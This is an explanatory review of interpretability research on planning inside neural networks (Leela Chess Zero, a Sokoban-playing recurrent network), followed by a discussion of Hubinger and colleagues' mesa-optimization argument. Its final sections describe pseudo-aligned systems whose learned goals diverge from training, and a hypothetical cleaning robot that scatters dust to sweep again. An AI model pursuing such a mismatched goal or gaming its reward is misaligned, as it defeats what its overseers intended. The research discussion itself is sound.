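A chess player, unlike a model recalling a chain of facts, has to choose among many legal moves, and how good each one is depends on what can follow it. The rules determine what each move leads to, and chess programs can find the best line in many positions. Researchers therefore know which later moves to look for inside a network, whereas a couplet has many possible good endings.

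Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external tree search. The search plays out many sequences of moves, using the network to help choose which moves to explore and to estimate how good the resulting positions are. The network can also play without the search, receiving only the current position and giving every legal move a probability in a single forward pass. Playing this way, it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Jenner and colleagues studied the network in this mode, so any look-ahead they found had to happen inside it.

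Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has one position for each of the 64 squares, whereas a language model has one per token. Attention can move information between any two squares in either direction. The score of a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might likewise store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

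Leela's skill alone is not evidence of look-ahead. The network learned by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier version ran, so it might have memorised which kinds of moves such searches favour.

### Choosing positions that call for look-ahead

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and the best line of play. They count each player's turn as one move, so in the knight sacrifice described earlier, the knight's move to g6 is the first move and the rook's checkmate on h4 is the third.

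They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple patterns are probably enough to solve those. They also discarded puzzles that Leela itself failed, since they would not have known which of many wrong lines to look for. They kept only puzzles in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, so that there was only one follow-up to find. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. In 83% of them, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects described below were weaker in the other 17%.

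The results therefore cover a narrow range of sharp positions. In comments on a post where Jenner and colleagues summarised their work, Jenner says the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

The researchers also used the weaker network to prepare the activation patching. For each puzzle, they looked for a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched in activations from the changed board, one square and one layer at a time, to find information that the weaker network had probably missed.

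### How the third move affects the first

The researchers measured each effect as a drop in the *log odds* of the correct first move, which is ln(p/(1 − p)) for a move with probability p. As expected, patching had the largest effect at the square where the two boards differed in early layers, and at the first move's landing square in late layers. In the middle layers, the third move's landing square had a surprisingly large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle other than these three lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

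For the third move to influence the first, information has to travel between their squares. One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12 (L12H12), often carries it. In the example, this head moves information from h4 to g6. A head has 64 × 64 such links, and the researchers set just this one to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, that lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

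Leela also has heads that connect squares a particular piece could travel between, such as "rook heads" for rooks. Out of 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, and they suspected that the network uses them to work out what a piece could do after a later move. To test this, they blocked some of what these heads carry. If a rook would land on h4 on the third move, for example, they blocked what the rook heads carry from h4 to every square except the one the rook comes from. The network could still represent the move, but these heads could no longer carry its effects. In 60% of puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this kind of block lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square, had little effect.

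Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move. It takes the square t<sub>1</sub> where the first move lands and rates every square y as a possible landing square t<sub>3</sub> for the third:

Pr(t<sub>3</sub> = y | t<sub>1</sub>) = softmax<sub>y</sub>((Uh<sub>y</sub>) · (Vh<sub>t1</sub>) + c)

Here h<sub>y</sub> and h<sub>t1</sub> are the activations at the two squares, and U, V and c are learned. The formula imitates how an attention head computes how strongly one square attends to another. The probe identified the right square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. Such high accuracy is possible only because the researchers selected puzzles with a predictable continuation. The peer-reviewed version by Jenner and colleagues adds that the findings also apply to Leela's estimate of who is winning, probably because it comes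 from the same layers.

Jenner discussed the weaknesses of this evidence with Filan (2024) in episode 38.3 of the podcast AXRP. In some puzzles the interventions had no effect. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but so did random changes of the same size. The team also had no result showing that adding a direction changed Leela's move. The case that the network uses the third move therefore rests on the patching and the attention heads.

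### One line or several

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela performs search, and they write that "we do not test whether Leela compares multiple different lines of play". Their results are also consistent with a network that examines one promising line and, if that line fails, plays some safe-looking move without examining that move.

Jenner told Filan that the experiments are also consistent with two procedures. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and find the move that prepares it, much as the path-finding networks work back from their goal. Or it might go through possible first moves and rate each by its best follow-up, which would be search.

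Cruz first tested how many moves ahead the network holds information about along a single line of play. In most groups of longer puzzles, patching the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect. For the seventh move, the player's fourth turn, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The claimed look-ahead of up to seven moves is thus the outer limit of a signal that weakens for later moves. Probes could also decode the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect of its own.

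To study alternative lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30%, and each move had a clear reply and a clear follow-up. The first and third moves of the two lines landed on four different squares, so Cruz could patch each square separately. The replacement activations came from a changed board on which both first moves were much less attractive.

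Patching the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A, which follows almost automatically because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1. If A and B were the only moves and had equal scores, lowering B's score by 1 would raise A's probability from 50% to 73% without changing A's score. More interestingly, patching the landing square of B's third move often raised the odds of A as well, and the same held with the lines reversed.

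Leela's preference between moves A and B depends on what follows each move, so the network does more than represent future moves. A network that processed only its preferred line would not behave this way.

But the result does not establish that Leela evaluates the two lines. The patch replaces all the information the activations hold about a square, so it cannot show whether that information includes an estimate of how good the line is. Two learned associations, each linking a first move to its usual follow-up, would produce the same effect. Cruz also found that L12H12 carries information within each line, with no significant links between them. The two lines may therefore interact only in the final scores. That could still be a parallel search if each score reflects where its line leads. The evidence is also thin, since the groups for which Cruz reports results contain 36 to 111 puzzles.

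Researchers could apply the test for evaluation described earlier by taking a board on which B's third move wins a rook instead of a pawn and copying in the activations for that move. If Leela compares the lines by their results, it should rank B above A only when B wins more material.

Jenner described an unpublished experiment that comes closer to showing search. The team set up a few positions in which either of two first moves began a winning attack. When they disrupted one of these moves, Leela still rated the position as winning. When they disrupted both, the rating fell by more than the two separate effects combined. Jenner takes this as a sign that the network computes something like "either of these wins" or the maximum of two values. A network that searches would take such a maximum, but so might one with two independent pattern detectors, each sufficient to signal a win. The experiment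 also tested Leela's rating of the position, not its choice of move, and the team never repeated it on a large set of puzzles.

### Calculating a line or recognising a tactic

A reader of the post by Jenner and colleagues proposed that Leela instead recognises tactical patterns spanning several moves. In training, it might learn that a knight move to g6 tends to win when the black king is on h8, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. Later it might learn exceptions, such as that the attack fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4 or if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check.

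A network that recognised patterns without looking ahead would still have to detect whether the rook can move to h4, so patching h4 would damage its answer even though it never represents the position after the move. The same objection applies to Cruz's test with two lines, because the network could recognise two patterns at once. Discarding the puzzles that a weaker network solves removes easy patterns but may leave difficult ones.

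Jenner replied that recognition and calculation are the ends of a spectrum. A network could memorise this attack for these exact squares, learn it for any corner of the board or any piece that captures on g6, or go further and learn a general procedure. Jenner puts Leela somewhere in the middle and cites the attention heads as evidence that it uses the same machinery in many different positions.

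Cruz's work on the attention head L12H12 supports this reply. The head responds most strongly when the opponent captures a piece on the square where it has just landed and the player then moves to another square. It responds to that sequence at moves one to three, three to five, or five to seven. If Leela had learned each tactic separately, we would have no reason to expect one head to play the same role at different depths. The experiment with the piece heads also supports this reply, because blocking a future rook's influence did damage specifically in the heads for rooks. These results are the strongest evidence against the idea that Leela relies on a large collection of unrelated patterns.

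They are less effective against the reader's restated objection, that the network could be recognising patterns built from shared parts. General circuits might compute which squares a rook or bishop can reach, while the network still has to learn from examples which combinations win. Testing the network on a combination that never occurred in training would distinguish the two accounts. If no training game contained a bishop blocking this checkmate, a pattern recogniser would wrongly play the knight to g6, whereas a network that follows the line would represent the rook on h4, then the bishop's reply, and reject the sacrifice.

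None of these experiments controlled Leela's training data. Cruz came closest with hand-built positions that contain two checkmates, which none of the four million Lichess puzzles do. Leela sometimes played neither checkmate, even in relatively simple cases. That fits pattern recognition slightly better than look-ahead, though Leela trained on the outcomes of games, where a slow win counts as much as a fast one.

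Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly altered rules. Success would be impressive, but failure would reveal little. Leela's only input is the board, and its knowledge of the rules is in its weights, so even a network that calculated every line would do so under the old rules.

Cruz concedes that the evidence can't settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The evidence supports look-ahead, but it is still unknown whether the network also works out the positions that later moves would produce.

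### Solutions that the final layers discard

Leela may not play the right move even when look-ahead finds it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a technique called the logit lens to read off the move Leela would choose after each layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the correct move ranked first after a middle or late layer but not in the final output.

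Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those require only two moves by the player. The correct move is usually a check or a capture, and 87% of the lines involve a sacrifice. In 68% of cases, Leela plays a quiet move instead.

With so many layers to read from, some will produce the correct move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move again stood out in the middle layers. Cutting the single link in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

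They also looked at forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first in the next-to-last layer. Cutting the link cost the correct move its top rank in 30% of these cases, so look-ahead was supporting the correct move in at least some positions shortly before the network dropped it. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final layer's MLP displaced it.

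Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to learned priors, meaning tendencies that are right on average in the training data. Their suspicion was that late layers favour safe play. To test it, they took measures such as king safety from Stockfish, another chess engine, and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change them:

Δc = Σ<sub>m</sub> π(m) [c(s<sub>m</sub>) − c(s)]

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, c(s) is the measure in the current position, and c(s<sub>m</sub>) is the measure after the move. As a made-up example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 20, then Δc is 7 − 6 = 1. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

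The researchers then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Steering at the most effective layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela's solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the steering also made it fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the problem, but the steering probably does more than stop that preference from overriding correct moves. With steering, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles for which no layer had ranked the right move first. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices and checks, so a general push towards aggressive moves would help even where the network hadn't worked out the solution. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how Leela implements the preference.

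Leela's preference for quiet moves could also have come from its training targets. The network learns to match how the tree search distributes its visits among moves, so if the search neglected sacrifices, the network would learn to neglect them too. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. The search spent an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move, so the network's output differs from its training target in these positions. The researchers think such positions probably never came up in training, and that the network applied a preference that works in ordinary games.

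The final layer improves Leela's play a great deal overall, even though it loses some solutions that earlier layers had found. In a tournament between versions of Leela that took their moves from different layers, the version using the next-to-last layer had a rating of 1670, and the full network had a rating of 2268.

The forgotten puzzles also show that Leela's choice of move does not always follow from its evaluations of the resulting positions. When Sandmann and colleagues played out both the correct move and the move that Leela preferred instead, the network gave the position after the correct move a better chance of winning in 97% of cases. But each evaluation took a new forward pass on a new position, so the network may not have had these evaluations when it chose.

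A network's internal planning therefore may not control what it does. Researchers who assumed that Leela's look-ahead determined its output would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of puzzles. If they had seen only the quiet moves, they might have concluded that the network could not find the sacrifices. In the complete engine, the external search can correct the mistake, though it needs more search than it would with the next-to-last layer's preferences. A network that acts directly on its output has no external search to correct it.

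## Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

Leela's developers built it to work with an external tree search. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play the puzzle game Sokoban without one. Any planning must therefore happen inside the network, and researchers have since traced much more of that process than they have in Leela.

A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and walls, with boxes and targets on it. The player moves up, down, left or right, and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. To push a box to the right, the player must first reach the square on its left. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playing area.

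Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban using model-free reinforcement learning. The network takes the board as input and outputs a move. It gets 10 points for solving the level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Training raises the probability of moves that brought more reward than expected. Guez and colleagues did not give the network a model of the rules, a planning algorithm or solved examples.

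The network is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), and its memory has the same layout as the board. The most studied version has three layers, each with 32 *channels*, and each channel stores one number for every square. To update a square, a layer mainly combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using small tables of weights called *kernels* that are the same everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. Its memory carries over to the next move, so it can continue a computation it began earlier.

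### More time before the first push

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A large network without memory solved 96%, and one with built-in forward simulation solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues then gave the trained network extra time to compute by replacing its moves with ones that do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which left the board unchanged. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve with the extra steps.

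*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gain of 4.7% from six waiting steps in a newly trained DRC with 1.29 million parameters. The extra time seems to prevent premature pushes. On levels that the network solved only with the six steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them.

The researchers also found that the network sometimes gains extra computing time by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level, and forcing the network to wait for six steps removes about three quarters of the early ones. When the researchers replaced a circle with waiting steps, the network followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels. They also trained versions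 that could choose to wait for a smaller penalty than moving, and these versions replaced much of their circling with waiting. Training therefore seems to have favoured the circles because they provide extra computing time.

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour, and asked how to describe a network that imitates a planning process almost perfectly. But extra time to compute before acting can also help a network that doesn't compare alternatives, so researchers had to examine what the DRC computes during that time.

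### Reading plans from the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues trained another DRC and looked for two concepts at every square: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The value of each concept can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the network goes on to do, so the researchers could only fill them in after the level had ended.

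Their probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, yet they far outperformed probes given the board itself. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square where that part will happen. Drawn as arrows, the probes' predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. In the 2024 network of Taufeeque and colleagues, a similar probe predicted box pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

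The probes, read after every tick, show how a plan forms. Some routes grow forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until the two parts meet. The network can extend several routes in the same tick. When Bush and colleagues gave it five waiting steps (15 extra ticks), the arrows matched its later behaviour more and more closely.

The network also revises its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor to a target. This would have blocked the corridor, so the player couldn't have reached the left side of the box to push it right, or another box and target beyond it. Within a few ticks, the network replaced the plan with a longer route. In another level, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target. One of them could reach no other target, and the network soon assigned the other box to a different one.

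Bush and colleagues then tried boards unlike those in training. The network still drew routes between boxes and targets when there were six boxes instead of four, or when there was no player on the board, though in some levels without a player it later lost the plan. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the network found another route. Walls never move during training, so the network can't have memorized this response.

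These observations led Bush and colleagues to call the process search-based and compare it to a bidirectional search that works on many routes in parallel. The network builds routes step by step towards a goal, abandons those that fail or conflict, and improves its routes with more computation. However, this part of their evidence is qualitative and comes from levels they designed to make the plans easy to see. The arrows show that a better route replaced a worse one, but not what caused the replacement.

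### Redirecting the network

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them by steering. They changed the network's activations at chosen squares by adding the probe's learned direction for one of its five answers.

The researchers built 25 levels with a short and a long path for the player to reach the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. Rotating and reflecting each level gave 200 of each kind. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the arrow leading into the long route at its start. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

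| Layer edited | Player's path: probe direction | Player's path: random direction | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for random directions varied widely, but the probe directions did clearly better in every layer. In the examples that Bush and colleagues illustrated, the edit also led the network to rebuild its whole planned route around the edited squares.

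The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues tested about 24,000 cases on ordinary hard levels. Changing the represented push direction at a box's square changed the actual push as intended in 49% of cases. The edits often failed when the new push would have trapped the box, for example against a wall it later had to leave. The success rate rose to 82.5% under a fairer measure, which counted an edit as successful if the network followed any of the three other directions that did not obviously trap the box in this way.

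The researchers suggest that this resistance arose because they had edited only one square, so the activations at the other squares still contained the old plan and contradicted the edit. If so, the resistance need not mean that the network checks where a push leads before carrying it out.

The edits show that the represented plan helps determine what the network does, so this is look-ahead and not only anticipation. But the edits would work equally well on a network that forms a single plan and never compares it with another, so they don't show whether this network compares plans. Finding that out requires knowing how the network forms its plans.

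### How a path grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the 2024 network's channels one at a time and found that 59 of the 96 store future moves. They called these *path channels*. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel at some square means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it right. Researchers can therefore read the plan from the network's memory without training a probe.

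Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan to push one box rightward across a square and later push another box down across the same square.

To test whether these path channels carry the plan, the researchers erased the information the channels had stored from the previous step, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

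Some kernels start paths by activating path channels at squares near boxes and targets. Other kernels extend these paths forward or backward. If "right" is active at a square, the box will land one square further right, so a forward kernel activates "right" there too. A box pushed right onto a target must have been on the square to the target's left, so a backward kernel activates "right" on that square, then on the one before it. Other kernels turn corners, but their weights are smaller, so a path runs straight unless something stops it.

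A simplified formula shows how these influences combine. Let R, L, U and D be the activations for pushing a box right, left, up and down. The new value of R at a square s is roughly

R<sub>new</sub>(s) = f[start(s) + kR(s) + aR(left of s) + bR(right of s) + c(D(above s) + U(below s)) − d(L(s) + U(s) + D(s)) − stop(s)]

Here k, a, b, c and d are positive weights, and f bounds the result. The terms with a and b extend a path forwards and backwards, and the term with c turns a corner. "Start" is the signal from nearby boxes and targets, and "stop" is a negative signal that keeps paths from running into walls or beyond targets. The terms with k and d make each direction reinforce itself and suppress the others at the same square. The real network spreads this computation over several channels and layers.

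The extension kernels encode where a box ends up after each push, which is part of the rules of Sokoban. The network learned this from rewards alone. The kernels also allow it to back out of a dead end. When a path hits a wall, its activation there becomes negative, and the kernels spread the negative value back along the path, square by square, until the path disappears.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a large level with a fork. The network worked backwards from the target and first continued straight, because the kernels for straight paths are stronger. That branch turned a corner and ran into a wall. Negative activation then spread back towards the fork and weakened the branch, while the other branch grew until it joined the path coming from the box. When the researchers changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones, the network kept the blocked branch and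 planned to push the box through the wall.

They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. The edit prevented the weakening in 85% of cases for the long-term channels and 49% for the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels have other functions, including the competition between directions.

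### One box and two routes

The competition is easiest to follow in a small level with one box and a target below and to the right of it. The player can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally long.

By the second tick of the first step, both routes are visible in the path channels. At the box's square, the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active. Over the next few ticks, the kernels extend each route from both ends and add the corners, while stop signals keep the routes from running past the target.

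Meanwhile, "down" and "right" suppress each other at the box's square. In this network, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does, so its small advantage grows until it dominates by the last tick of the second step. The extension kernels carry this result along the routes, so the path that starts by going down becomes stable and the other fades.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this mechanism *winner-takes-all*. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. So the network holds two routes at once, and these kernels make it drop one.

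The network usually chooses the shorter of two routes because that route's two ends meet sooner. One experiment tested whether length itself also matters, using a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. The network started with all but two squares of each route already in its memory, and it chose the longer route, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When three squares were missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. Its preference for short routes thus depends on which route connects first, and its memory contains no estimate of either route's total length.

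### Whether this is search

Of the five cases, the Sokoban network comes closest to search. In the level with two routes, it represents both at once, each as a whole sequence of pushes. By contrast, the alternatives in Claude's couplet, "rabbit" and "habit", are only possible last words.

The network also represents the consequences of its alternatives. Its kernels compute where each push would move a box, using the walls on the current board. When someone adds a wall, the network finds a new route, which a stored successor representation would fail to do. Its representation of consequences may be incomplete. Spreading negative values back from walls explains how it leaves a dead end, but doesn't by itself explain how it detects that the player can't get behind a box, as in the blocked corridor.

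It is less clear whether the network attaches a *value* to each alternative. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search much as this reference does, but also required the network to select the plan with the highest value. They trained a probe to find each plan's value, without success. They also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the partial solution that looks most promising. The network did not need more waiting steps on levels where A* examined more positions.

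The comparison with A* is weak evidence against search, as the researchers acknowledge, because the network might search with a different heuristic. A* is also slow on levels with many branches because it extends them one by one, whereas the DRC extends them all in the same tick. The failed probe is stronger evidence against search, but the 2025 work suggests a reason for the failure. The network may not have a single number for each plan, only strengths spread over the squares of a path.

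Taufeeque and colleagues compare these strengths to a Q function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how much future reward an action will bring in a given situation. Targets create positive activation and walls create negative activation, the kernels spread both along the paths, and the network selects the strongest direction at a square. The edit at the wall supports this comparison, because changing only what the network represented about the end of a branch made it keep a branch it would otherwise have rejected. None of the experiments on rhyme, factual questions or chess gave such clear evidence that a network computes a value rather than just storing it.

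Unlike a true Q function, the path channels don't give a longer route a lower value, even though every step reduces the total reward. Which plan wins also depends on accidents of training, such as the slightly stronger self-reinforcement of "down". Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving an obstacle or the player by one square can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

Critics could therefore describe the process as a race in which the first path to connect suppresses the rest without any evaluation, but some standard search algorithms also work like a race. Breadth-first search explores everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It finds a shortest route without rating routes by length, because shorter routes reach the goal first. If it were given two half-finished routes with no record of their lengths, it could make the same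 mistake as the DRC did with the routes of 13 and 7 squares.

The implicit preference for short routes does not rule out search, but it does show that the network's criterion is crude. The network checks whether a path connects a box to a target without hitting an obstacle, and otherwise favours whichever path is early or strong. The level with two routes and the level with the fork are good evidence of search as defined here, which requires only that alternatives be evaluated against some criterion. The evidence is insufficient if search also requires the network to estimate the reward from each complete plan and pick the plan with the highest estimate.

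Two other findings support the claim. Given more computation, the network improves its plans by replacing poor routes with better ones. Its kernels also work on boards much larger than those in training, once researchers replace the output stage, which only fits a 10 × 10 grid. On a zigzag course, the network handled grids up to 15 × 15 but lost the path on larger ones because the activation faded with distance. Making the kernels that maintain the memory 20% stronger raised the limit to 25 × 25.

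None of these tests gives the network a different kind of goal; it always connects boxes to targets. It also could not pass a revaluation test in which one target suddenly becomes worth more than another, because its input doesn't include rewards and so it couldn't detect the change.

### The claim of an agentic mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work "answers, in the affirmative, the question of whether or not agentic mesa-optimizers exist". They use "agentic" to exclude an earlier example, a transformer that performs a form of linear regression on the data in its prompt. Such a network may optimise something internally, but it does not act in an environment to reach a goal.

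The paper argues that parts of the DRC correspond to four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of which states follow from which actions, a rule for what to explore next, and a value function for choosing a plan. It identifies the activations in the path channels as the value function, which the network learned rather than simply copied from the training reward.

How convincing this is depends mostly on the second part, Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that the system explicitly represent its objective. The network represents the targets and extends paths from them, but the instruction to connect boxes to targets seems to lie in the kernels, not in an activation that researchers could replace with a different goal. The DRC qualifies as a mesa-optimizer if fixed weights that favor one kind of outcome count as an explicit objective. If the objective has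 to be separable from the search, Taufeeque and colleagues have shown a goal-directed search but not yet a mesa-objective.

The example is also narrow. The network plays one game, and its memory has the same layout as the board, which makes it easy to spread activation from square to square. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four further networks, and the winner-takes-all pattern in most of them, but all had the same architecture. They caution that a transformer might learn something else. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network without memory and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they don't give a comparable account of the mechanism.

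The explanation is incomplete even for the main network. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of its channels, and they don't know what determines when it switches from one box to another.

The DRC also doesn't show a trained system pursuing a harmful goal of its own. Its goal is to put boxes on targets, which is what training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues identify only one difference from the training objective, which is that the network's goal leaves out the penalty per step, and they consider this benign. The omission made the network choose the longer route when they filled in most of both routes by hand, but in ordinary play the shorter route usually connects first, so the network tends to save steps anyway.

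## What the findings mean for arguments about mesa-optimization

As far as researchers can tell, the search in the Sokoban network aims at what training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues worry about trained systems whose search aims at something else. They compare such systems to people. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, and this produced brains that plan. But people mostly plan for things like food and company, and some decide not to have children. Evolution is the *base optimizer* here, as gradient descent is in machine learning, and spreading genes is its base objective. People's own goals are their mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues present this as an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

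Their argument has five premises:

1. Training can produce a network that searches internally.
2. The search serves an objective that the network itself represents.
3. This objective can differ from the base objective, even in a network that does well in training.
4. The objective persists from one situation to the next and concerns the world outside the network.
5. The network is capable enough for this to matter.

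If all five are true of the same system, it will competently pursue something nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that machine learning systems of the time certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that it was unknown whether future ones would.

### Why training might favour search

One reason to expect networks to learn search is that some tasks are very varied. A few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. But if nearly every situation is new, a network can't learn a rule for each one during training, while one that searches can work out what to do when the situation arises.

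Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and there are N situations that each need a completely different policy. Producing a network that can supply x bits of its own in any situation costs training f(x) bits. Training has to spread the rest over all N situations, so the total for each situation is

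(P − f(x))/N + x

The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. In a made-up example, P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best x is 1, and each situation gets 49.5 bits from training and 1 from the network's own search. With ten, the best x is 5, and the amounts are 7.5 and 5. With twenty, the best x is 10, which uses all of P, so each situation gets 10 bits from the network's search and none from training. Real situations have more in common than the model assumes, and Hubinger and colleagues call several of its assumptions questionable.

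Another reason is compression. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes can be simpler than a list of every turn in one long maze. Training might therefore produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze.

A third reason applies especially to language models. People often plan and compare options, so a network that predicts people well may need to reproduce some of that process, and it could then use the same process to make its own choices. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this could happen even if the task is not explicitly about people, as long as people generated the training data.

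Search is also less likely if a network has little time to compute, because training then has to do more of the computation in advance and store the results as rules of thumb. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never arrive at a search procedure that only helps once most of its parts are in place. Memory, however, makes search more likely, because the network can store intermediate results and continue from them.

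The Sokoban network fits these expectations well, since its levels vary, it is small, and its memory carries over from move to move. Chess is less clear. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a straightforward network trained by reinforcement learning to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela plays well in a single forward pass, but the evidence so far shows only that it looks ahead, not that it compares lines of play by their results. Leela also learned by imitating an external search, so it doesn't quite match the case they had in mind. The considerations conflict for language models, because their training text is varied and comes from people, but they have only a fixed number of layers to compute each token.

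### What rhymes and chains of facts add

When writing a rhyme, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line, and the representation affected the words leading up to it. This largely removes the objection that the mesa-optimization argument doesn't apply to language models because next-token training doesn't reward preparing for later output. On two-step questions, models can also compute an intermediate result and use it without writing it down.

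Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen-3 models were also trained to follow instructions, so they don't show what next-token training achieves alone. The base version of Gemma-2-2B, which didn't have this further training, is better evidence, and it had features for later tokens in the code it was writing. The versions of GPT-2 that Wu and colleagues trained only to predict text also prepared for later tokens, but gained little from it. Next-token training can therefore produce hidden preparation, though further training may have contributed to the most striking examples.

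The findings provide less evidence about objectives. "Rabbit" is a target, a particular outcome that the model writes towards. An objective would be a standard for ranking possible targets, such as how well a line ending in "rabbit" or "habit" would rhyme and make sense. Nobody has found such a standard in Claude's activations. "Texas" is an intermediate step towards "Austin", not a target. The hinted answer of 4 in the cosine problem is a target, but the user supplied it, and a different hint replaces it.

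To be dangerous, the objective would also have to differ from what training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and both would earn full reward. A maze with blue doors and red objects would show which it had learned. They call a system *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in every situation it might meet later.

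*Risks from Learned Optimization* predicts mismatches between a model's learned goal and its training objective, partly because a substitute goal can be easier to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later. A child who wants to avoid pain doesn't need to make this calculation. Similarly, a cleaning robot might learn to maximize how often it sweeps a dusty floor, which works until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again.

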